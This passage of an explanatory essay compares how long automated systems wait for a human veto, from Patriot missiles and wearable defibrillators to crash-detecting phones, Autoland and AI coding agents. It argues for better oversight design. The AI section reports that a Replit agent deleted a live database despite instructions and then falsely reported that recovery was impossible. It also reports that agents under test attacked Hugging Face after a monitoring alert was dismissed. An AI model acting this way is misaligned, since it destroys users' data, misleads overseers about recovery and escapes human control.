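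ARI accepts that a fixed five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed, so its proposal excludes defences against incoming munitions and lets commanders waive the minimum delay. ARI also points out that US systems already tolerate delays caused by slow communications. That doesn't make a fixed delay harmless, because it may add to the existing ones.

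How much the delay matters depends on the target. In five seconds, an attack boat at 40 knots travels about 100 metres, while a missile at 1,000 metres per second travels 5 kilometres. Waiting five seconds to fire at a boat that is still several kilometres away will often make little difference, even if the boat's crew does not have to wait. With a missile 20 seconds away, the same wait uses up a quarter of the time left. Excluding incoming missiles from the rule therefore removes the cases where the objection to waiting is most persuasive.

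If that exclusion depended on the computer's classification, it would also have exempted both Patriot shootdowns, because the computer had labelled both aircraft as missiles. A rule could instead require a pause whenever friendly aircraft might be nearby and the defenders can safely wait, however the computer labels the target. But commanders would need to know how long they could safely wait, and a broad power to waive the rule might mean it has little effect in wartime.

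### Understanding, time and the capacity to intervene

Faris divides meaningful human control into three parts: understanding the situation and the system well enough to judge the system's conclusion, having enough time to use that understanding, and being able in practice to withhold, change or stop the action. A minimum delay provides only the time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had some time and could have held fire, but they did not understand enough to see why they should.

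Operators can also run out of time because a system produces too many decisions. Faris discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identified up to 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets, with operators spending about 20 seconds checking each one. Checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours at that rate, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Faris therefore proposes both a minimum time for each review and a limit on how many targets the system can put forward. Without the limit, a commander facing a long queue would be under pressure to shorten the reviews again.

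Faris, by contrast, argues that people can't usefully review each launch of an automatic defence against rockets and missiles in the few seconds available, so they should exercise control beforehand by choosing where to place the system and what it may fire at. Faris treats the legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilians as barely relevant, because the system fires at munitions and not at people. The Patriot shootdowns show that this assumption can fail when the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile. They also support the case for control in advance. If the Army had limited the computer's criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have, the computer might never have classified the Tornado as a threat.

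## Devices that act when their user does not answer

A defibrillator vest sounds an alarm when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, and gives an electric shock unless the patient presses two buttons. The patient only has to show that they are awake, whereas an air defence operator has to judge whether the computer has identified a target correctly. Some phones similarly call the emergency services after a car crash if the user does not respond, and one system lands a light aircraft when the pilot may have passed out.

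The evidence on these devices is more direct than in the earlier cases, because people can cancel a real automatic action in a real emergency. The effect of the time allowed for cancelling is still an inference.

### How much silence proves

How strongly silence suggests that a person is unconscious depends on how often conscious people fail to answer in time. If unconscious people never answer, then after w seconds of silence

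odds that the person is unconscious = odds before the prompt / m(w),

where m(w) is the share of conscious people who have not answered after w seconds.

Suppose 1 alarm in 100 comes from someone who is unconscious, and conscious people respond as in the earlier worked example, with a median of 6 seconds. In the right-hand column, suppose also that 1% of conscious people never notice the prompt.

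| Window | Chance that a silent person is unconscious | The same, if 1% never notice the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 6% | 6% |
| 15 s | 23% | 19% |
| 30 s | 94% | 49% |
| 60 s | almost 100% | 50% |

In both columns, silence is much stronger evidence that the user is unconscious after 30 seconds than after 15. But if some people never notice the prompt, waiting another 30 seconds adds almost nothing. Half of the silent people are still conscious, so the designer needs to make the prompt more noticeable rather than extend the wait.

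### A shock that the patient can hold off

The LifeVest, from the American company ZOLL, is for people at risk of sudden cardiac arrest who can't have an implanted defibrillator or refuse one. It treats two abnormal rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, so the patient soon passes out. In ventricular tachycardia, the heart beats dangerously fast, but the patient may stay conscious. The company's brochure and Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, describe what happens next:

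1. The vest takes 5 to 6 seconds to recognise the rhythm and another 10 to confirm it.
2. It vibrates and then sounds a siren, which gets louder.
3. A voice warns the patient that a shock is possible.
4. The pads release a gel that conducts the shock and reduces burns.
5. A voice tells bystanders not to touch the patient.
6. The vest gives the shock, and can repeat it up to four times.

ZOLL's LifeVest, a wearable defibrillator, by default gives the patient 25 seconds to respond before a shock if the rhythm looks like fibrillation and 60 seconds if it looks like tachycardia, according to the *LifeVest Clinician Brochure*. Including detection time, the shock for fibrillation comes roughly 40 seconds after the rhythm begins. The longer wait suits tachycardia because patients may still be awake and some episodes end by themselves. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang,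 Lacour and colleagues, 2024), a study of 134 patients at a Berlin hospital, reports 13 tachycardias that stopped within 30 seconds and nine that lasted longer.

*Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports VEST, a randomised trial in people who had just had a heart attack. The trial assigned 1,524 of them to receive a defibrillator vest for three months and 778 to go without it. Abnormal heart rhythms killed 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

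The vests sounded 57,451 alarms, half of which lasted 7 seconds or less. Only 29 participants in the vest group received a shock, which was appropriate for 20 of them (1.3% of the group) and inappropriate for nine (0.6%). An alarm was therefore very unlikely to lead to a shock, but most patients who received one needed it. The patient's silence only partly explains this, because the vest also stops the sequence if the signal returns to normal.

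Other estimates of inappropriate shocks range from none to about 2% of patients over three months. Kovacs and colleagues found none among 456 Swiss patients. Dang and colleagues also found none in Berlin, but cite a meta-analysis that put the figure at 2%. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015) gives a rate for adults of 0.00024 per day of use, which also comes to about 2% over 90 days.

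### What pressing the buttons proves

Unlike a drone operator who vetoes a strike, a patient who presses the buttons is not claiming that the device's action would be a mistake, and the abnormal rhythm may be real. Kovacs and colleagues reviewed 2,996 recordings that lasted at least 30 seconds and found 111 genuine episodes. Only 17 of these ended in a shock, and in 89 others the patient was conscious and held the shock off.

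This is usually sensible, because a shock is painful and a conscious patient may have time to get help. But the patient may later lose consciousness. In VEST, 69 participants stopped a shock by pressing the buttons. Three of them received an appropriate shock within a few minutes but died, and a fourth died 12 hours later, also after an appropriate shock. These deaths show why a single press should only postpone the action. Pressing was not necessarily a mistake, though, since the patients were seriously ill and might have died after an earlier shock too.

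ZOLL has changed how patients use the buttons on its wearable defibrillator. On the older models that the FDA describes, the patient holds both buttons down to pause the sequence that leads to a shock, and the sequence resumes on release. Someone who passes out will probably let go, so holding the buttons keeps confirming that the patient is awake. ZOLL's *Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator Model 5100 Patient Manual* (2022) tells patients to press and release the buttons quickly. A short press is easier, but it shows only that the patient was conscious at that moment. The vest therefore has to prompt again if the abnormal rhythm continues, much as a train's vigilance device does at intervals.

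The test can also fail if someone other than the patient presses the buttons. ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, a card for ambulance crews, calls it a "patient consciousness test" and warns that only the patient should touch the buttons. A relative who presses them to stop the siren could prevent a shock that the patient needs.

### Why some conscious patients don't press

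VEST's published results do not explain why nine participants received shocks they didn't need. The FDA describes three cases in young patients. In two, electrical noise in the signal set off the alarm and the patient did not press the buttons. In the third, the patient was wearing the vest over her clothes.

According to ZOLL's patient manual, riding a motorcycle or using some lawnmowers can produce vibrations that the vest detects as an abnormal rhythm, and the same noise and vibration can keep the wearer from noticing the alert. A false alarm and a missed prompt may therefore happen together, and a designer who assumed the two errors were independent would underestimate that risk. The Patriot operators near Karbala made a similar mistake when they gave too much weight to matching reports.

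Frequent false alarms could also make patients stop wearing the vest. An Austrian registry study, *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction*, classed 97.5% of 2,788 automatic alarms as inappropriate. Patients in Berlin stopped 61% of false alarms by hand, pressing an average of 1.9 times per alarm. The repeated effort often made their hearts race from stress. One man there stopped wearing the vest because of frequent false alarms and then died of sudden cardiac arrest.

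His case seems unusual. Swiss patients with three or more alarms a month wore the vest for nearly 21 hours a day, about as long as patients with fewer. Alarms could still discourage use. Patients who wear the vest longer also have more time to get alarms, which could hide such an effect. Kovacs and colleagues also cite a small study in which 64% of patients said the vest made them feel safe and 29% feared a shock. The fear was more common among those with frequent alarms.

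Whether patients wear the vest may matter more than a few seconds' difference in its timing. Of the 48 participants who died in the vest group of the VEST trial, only 12 were wearing the vest at the time.

### Phones that mistook skiers for crash victims

Crash Detection, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 14 in 2022, now gives people 40 seconds to respond. After detecting what seems to be a severe car crash, the phone or watch sounds an alarm and displays an alert for 10 seconds. The user can call for help at once or dismiss the alert. If they do neither, a 30-second countdown begins, with loud whoops and strong vibrations or taps on the wrist. The device then calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message giving its location.

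An earlier version of Apple's page gave a countdown of only 10 seconds, so the total time before a call has since doubled from 20 to 40 seconds. Neither version gives a reason for the length. The shorter countdown may have contributed to the many false calls from ski resorts in the feature's first winter, though some skiers would probably have missed a longer one too.

A phone can mistake a chairlift ride for a car journey and a sudden stop at the bottom of the slope for a crash, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023). Summit County in Colorado received more than 70 false alerts over the Christmas weekend. The county's monthly total of automatic crash notifications rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911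 teams*. Pitkin County, also in Colorado, was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day, and none had been a real emergency on the slopes, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023).

Dispatchers had to check every call. In Summit County, two call-takers rang the phone back, and if nobody answered, ski patrol went to the location. Trina Dummer, who ran the centre, complained that this diverted essential resources from people who needed them. Assuming, for illustration, that each of the 973 notifications from those three months took 15 minutes of staff time, they would have taken about 243 hours in total.

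Many of the skiers did not know that their phones had called. Suzie Butterfield, a dispatch supervisor in a different Summit County, in Utah, told KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology* that people often didn't respond at first but apologised when she called back. They resemble the 1% in the right-hand column of the earlier table, who are silent only because they did not notice the prompt. A skier wearing a helmet in the wind can easily miss an alert from a phone in a jacket pocket.

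AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection still sending deluge of false alarms from skiers* reports that Butterfield nevertheless asked skiers to leave the feature on, because someone might hit a tree and lie unconscious where nobody could see them. But her centre got only three to five calls a day, far fewer than Summit County in Colorado, so it could check them more easily.

Apple updated the detection software twice in late 2022 to reduce false calls and sent four employees to watch the Colorado dispatchers for a day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to False Crash Detection Report* (2023). Summit County's January total was still higher than December's, but there may have been more skiers in January, and more of them may have owned the new phones, so the increase doesn't show that the updates failed. Apple also began advising people to stay on the line after an accidental call and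 tell the responder they are safe, which saves the dispatcher from having to call back or send someone to look.

### Pilots who let the aircraft land itself

Garmin's Autoland takes over a light aircraft, chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing and lands. The Air Current traces the idea to an accident in which the crew lacked the oxygen to stay conscious. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a single button. It can also start by itself, for example after sustained use of Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode, which automatically brings the aircraft down when cabin pressure is abnormally low.

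Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically when the pressure fell below safe levels. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

Early coverage, such as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, said the system landed the plane because the pilot could no longer fly, and the system's automated messages also reported an incapacitated pilot. The operator then corrected this account, saying in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the pilots were conscious and deliberately left the system in control as a "conservative judgment". heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency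 for the first time* adds that they had put on oxygen masks.

The correction is plausible but comes from the operator, which has an interest in showing that its crew acted well. Several outlets repeat it, but that is not independent confirmation. In its initial statement, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025), Garmin confirmed the activation and the landing but did not mention the pilots' condition.

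If the operator is right, the pilots let the aircraft continue because they agreed with what it was doing, and the system misinterpreted their silence. The earlier formula does not account for this kind of error. A patient wearing a defibrillator is unlikely to agree to a shock while awake, so their silence is less ambiguous. But someone injured in a car crash might let the countdown run out because they want the ambulance.

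In the pilots' case, the mistake affected only what controllers believed. It could still matter if controllers or rescue crews prepared for unconscious people and had less attention for another aircraft. A designer could prevent the mistake by letting pilots confirm that they are conscious and want the landing to continue.

### Which mistake each delay is meant to avoid

Each device's time limit has to balance the harm of acting when a conscious user has missed the prompt against the harm of waiting while an unconscious user gets worse.

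| Device | Time before it acts | If it acts on a conscious person | If it waits for an unconscious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator, fibrillation | 25 s after the alarm starts | A painful shock, which could disturb a normal heartbeat | The heart pumps almost no blood |
| Defibrillator, tachycardia | 60 s after the alarm starts | The same | The heart may still supply the brain, but could get worse |
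| iPhone or Apple Watch | 40 s after the alert starts | Dispatchers have to check a false call | Help arrives later |
| Autoland, after a loss of pressure | After a sustained emergency descent | An unplanned landing | The aircraft may fly on with nobody in control |

The same 20-second delay can matter little for one device and a great deal for another. If an ambulance takes 10 minutes to arrive, Apple's longer countdown adds about 3% to the wait. Adding 20 seconds to the defibrillator's response time for fibrillation would extend the time the patient has almost no blood flow from about 40 seconds to 60, an increase of 50%.

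In VEST, about a quarter of the defibrillator's alarms lasted more than 12 seconds. If the vest had waited only 12 seconds before giving a shock, and everything else had stayed the same, more than 14,000 alarms would have ended in a shock, or about nine for every participant in the vest group. Nearly all of those shocks would have been unnecessary. Patients who knew they had only 12 seconds would probably press sooner, but they would have to be much faster to make such a short window acceptable.

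A longer window also looks unattractive. Nine participants in the trial received inappropriate shocks, and one hospital admission was for such a shock. Even if an extra 20 seconds had prevented all of these shocks, it would also have delayed treatment for up to 20 participants who needed it, 14 of whom survived to the end of the trial. If the delay had killed even one of those 14, most people would think the longer window was not worth it.

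Autoland can avoid some of this conflict by acting in stages. An emergency descent brings the aircraft into thicker air, where an unconscious pilot may recover, and it does little harm if the pilot is conscious. The system can therefore start the descent without waiting for an answer and check on the way down whether anyone takes control. The defibrillator has no comparable first step, because a weaker shock would still hurt a conscious patient and might not restart an unconscious patient's heart.

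## AI agents: approval times, automatic containment and undoing

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks using other software. It can edit files, run commands and send messages, often faster than anyone can follow. An agent that acts every 2 seconds will have taken 15 actions by the time a person has spent 30 seconds reading about the first. A 30-second veto window before each action would add more than four hours to a job of 500 actions.

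Designers can instead let a person check the whole plan before the agent starts, or make the agent's actions easy to undo and let it act. The evidence on timing is again indirect and comes from product documentation, a mathematical model and an experiment in which people gave an agent advice.

### Thirty seconds to read a plan

Devin, Cognition's coding agent, searches the user's code and proposes a plan. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin by default waits 30 seconds for feedback and then goes ahead. Users can change this setting, or switch from management by exception to management by consent by clicking "Wait for my approval", which holds the plan until they respond.

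The drone operators at MIT also had 30 seconds, but they only had to check a target and an action. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 120 words in that time, and a detailed plan with code is probably longer. The 30-second default may be long enough for a user to notice that Devin has misunderstood the request, but not to check the plan properly. A user who needs more time can stop the countdown by clicking the button once.

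In most coding tasks nothing gets worse while the agent waits, so a timer that lets it start without approval mainly saves users who are away from returning to find no work done. Google's coding agent, Jules, has such a timer and eventually approves its own plan if the user leaves the page. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says there is "no need to babysit" but doesn't give the timer's length. Unlike an unanswered defibrillator alarm, which is evidence that the patient needs the shock, an absent user's silence is no evidence that the plan is right.

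Google has a second agent review the plans that no person reviews. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that the review cut task failure rates by 9.5% and added a little time. If that is a relative reduction and 20 in 100 of these tasks failed before, about 18 would still fail. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, as the two Patriot batteries near Karbala did.

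The wait could also depend on how confident the agent is. When Cognition released Devin 2.1, it said that Devin would wait for approval if it was not confident in its plan and otherwise proceed. Cognition also said it would remove the setting for proceeding automatically. The documentation still described that setting and the 30-second default in July 2026, so Cognition may have decided to keep them.

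Waiting only when the agent is unsure gives the user less to review but doesn't stop mistakes the agent is confident about. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are wrong, and the agent is unsure about 20 plans, including 6 of the wrong ones. The user reviews only those 20 plans and could catch six mistakes, but the other four go ahead without delay.

### Isolating a computer first and asking later

Some security software acts before anyone can object. Microsoft says that when Defender XDR detects an attack on an organisation's network, it can cut off a suspicious device's communications or suspend a compromised account. An analyst can reverse either step afterwards. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how the incident page labels the affected devices and accounts so that the analyst can find and release them.

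An example with invented numbers shows why this can be better than waiting. Suppose 30% of alarms are false, and wrongly isolating a computer costs an employee half an hour before an analyst releases it. In a real attack, another computer becomes infected every 5 minutes, and each takes 8 hours to clean. The expected costs per alarm are:

- Acting at once: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours.
- Waiting 10 minutes for a veto: 0.7 × 2 × 8 = 11.2 hours, even if the analyst vetoes every false alarm.

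With these numbers, any wait longer than about 8 seconds costs more than all the false alarms it could prevent.

A chance to undo can therefore replace a delay when a mistaken action does little harm before someone reverses it. The harm depends on what the system isolates and how soon someone notices the mistake. If the system cuts off a hospital computer that controls a patient's treatment, reconnecting it half an hour later may not repair the harm. An employee whose computer can't communicate needs a phone or another computer to report the mistake. If the system wrongly isolates a server on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, the server stays isolated for about 60 hours instead of half an hour. A veto window would be no better, because nobody would be there to use it.

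Microsoft's page does not report how often the product isolates the wrong device or how quickly analysts release a device isolated by mistake, so readers cannot judge from it how well the arrangement works.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's own actions. A change to a file is easy to reverse if the project keeps earlier versions, but a sent email is not. A designer could let an agent edit files without waiting but require approval before it sends anything. The means of undoing an action should also be independent of the agent. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, which could have stopped a user from trying.

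### Why people avoid the emergency stop

People can also be reluctant to stop a system that is going wrong. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), Thomas Herrmann of Ruhr University Bochum argues that this is because an emergency stop can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. He says people tend to let the process run instead, or find an unofficial way around it.

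He proposes a third option, which he calls intervention. A person makes a temporary, limited change to what the system does. The system stays active in the background and takes over again after a set time, after a particular event or when the person tells it to. Intervenability means that a system gives people the information and controls they need to intervene.

His clearest example is automatic emergency braking in trucks. Cars joining a motorway can come close enough in front of a truck to trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the system off there and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the braking for a preset time and signals when it is active again. A driver who suspended the system for a minute at each of 20 junctions a day would leave the truck unprotected for 20 minutes, while one who switched it off and forgot about it with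 4 hours still to drive would leave it unprotected for 12 times as long.

The timer here limits how long a person can keep the automation off, whereas a veto window limits how long they can delay it. The truck may brake while a car is still joining if the suspension is too short, and goes unprotected longer than necessary if it is too long. Herrmann wants organisations to check whether the suspension is the right length, and to treat frequent interventions as a sign that the system needs a permanent change.

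A user could similarly bar an agent from one folder for ten minutes while it keeps working elsewhere. People would probably do this more readily than abandon a job that has been running for six hours. But letting the agent resume automatically is a bad idea if the user paused it because they suspected a serious mistake. If a phone call distracts the user until the pause ends, the agent will go back to making the mistake.

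Herrmann supports his argument with examples rather than experiments, and notes that nobody has yet designed a complete interface of this kind. His explanation for why people avoid the stop button is plausible, but he does not test it.

### When to take control back, and for how long

A supervisor who takes over from an agent also has to decide when to hand the work back. Yan and colleagues modeled both decisions on the assumption that an agent's mistakes come in clusters. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then misread the confusing result.

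They represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. With only one kind of incident and a simple exponential decay, the rate at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past incidents, α is the jump after each one and β is how fast the effect fades. The full model has two kinds of incident, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can trigger the other.

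Suppose the background rate is one incident an hour, and each incident raises the rate by three an hour, an increase that halves every 10 minutes. A supervisor who wants to hand back control once the rate is below 1.5 an hour must wait about 26 minutes after a single incident, or about 36 minutes after two in quick succession. Any new incident during the wait lengthens it.

Instead of using a fixed threshold like this, Yan and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to balance the quality of the project against risk and the costs of operating, checking and switching control between the AI and the human. The policy did better than leaving either one in charge throughout. In runs that began with the AI in control, it scored −93.6 and the AI alone −98.1, where higher is better. In runs that began with the human in control, it scored −94.7 and the human alone −96.0. Without the record of when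 incidents had happened, the policy scored −97.2 in the human-first runs, which is worse than the human alone.

The best amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began with the AI in control, the human was in control 46% of the time under the standard settings. This share fell to 0.9% when incidents triggered each other half as strongly, and rose to 74% when they did so 50% more strongly. A real supervisor would struggle to estimate that strength accurately enough to know which case applied.

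Yan and colleagues used records of real agents only to test whether past incidents help predict later ones. In one test, on 78 held-out coding sessions containing 52 incidents, a model that used the incident history predicted the timing of incidents better than one that did not. The gain in log-likelihood was 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), equivalent to giving each incident about 21% more probability on average. Using the history also improved predictions in a second set of records, from 950 runs on other tasks.

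These gains don't show that one mistake causes the next. An agent may make several unrelated mistakes in the same session because the task is harder. Past incidents would still be a good reason to watch that session closely, but correcting one mistake would not prevent the others, contrary to the model's assumption. Yan and colleagues also call their analysis exploratory and their incident labels provisional.

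The model is a poor guide to emergencies for two reasons. It assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately, although Yan and colleagues acknowledge that late detection could let incidents build up. The supervisor also controls only how likely a takeover is from moment to moment, not when it happens. If the average wait for a takeover is one minute, about 5% of waits will be longer than 3 minutes. Yan and colleagues therefore exclude emergency stops, which need a separate control that works immediately.

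### Five seconds to advise a game-playing agent

*Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects people who work with an AI agent. Thirty computing students at McMaster University in Canada first played the video game Pac-Man alone. An agent then took over and occasionally asked them which way to go. In one five-minute round they had unlimited time to answer, and in the other the agent disregarded their advice if they took longer than 5 seconds. Half the participants had the unlimited round first.

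| | Unlimited time first | 5 seconds first |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the agent afterwards | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Said their self-confidence had fallen | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

Shajari and colleagues conclude that urgency did not affect trust but could damage self-confidence when people had no time to get used to the agent first. The difference in self-confidence is hard to attribute to chance. But both groups faced the same amount of time pressure, so the difference relates to the order of the rounds. This suggests letting new users practise without a time limit before setting a short one.

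Participants rated their trust in the agent only after playing both rounds, so the experiment could not compare trust after a 5-second window with trust after an unlimited one. The overall rise in trust, from 20% of participants to 70%, is also doubtful, because the first questionnaire asked about AI agents in general and the second about this particular one. People may have trusted a Pac-Man player more than AI agents in general from the start.

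The participants were giving advice in a game, not stopping a dangerous action, and self-confidence is different from perceived control. Still, about three-quarters disagreed that the agent should play without human interaction, even though most said they trusted it.

### An alert two weeks before the attack

Time to intervene helps only if someone knows that intervention is needed. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July and found evidence on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents might have been involved.

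Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI about the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they had plenty of time but misjudged the danger. They may have been reluctant to stop a running process, as Herrmann describes, but that is a guess. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

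Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. At 30 seconds each, one person would have needed about 142 hours to read them. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the log in hours, and has changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A faster alert gives people more time to act, but they can still dismiss it, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

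### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The article does not set a minimum time for any of this.

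The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Many coding agents will probably fall outside the duty, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for, not on how independently it acts.

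Technical standards that support the Act could be more specific about time. They could adopt the NRC's test for reactor operators and require the provider to show that people can notice and correct a mistake within the time available. A single time limit would hardly suit both software that ranks job applicants, where a reviewer can take a day, and a machine that could injure someone within a second.
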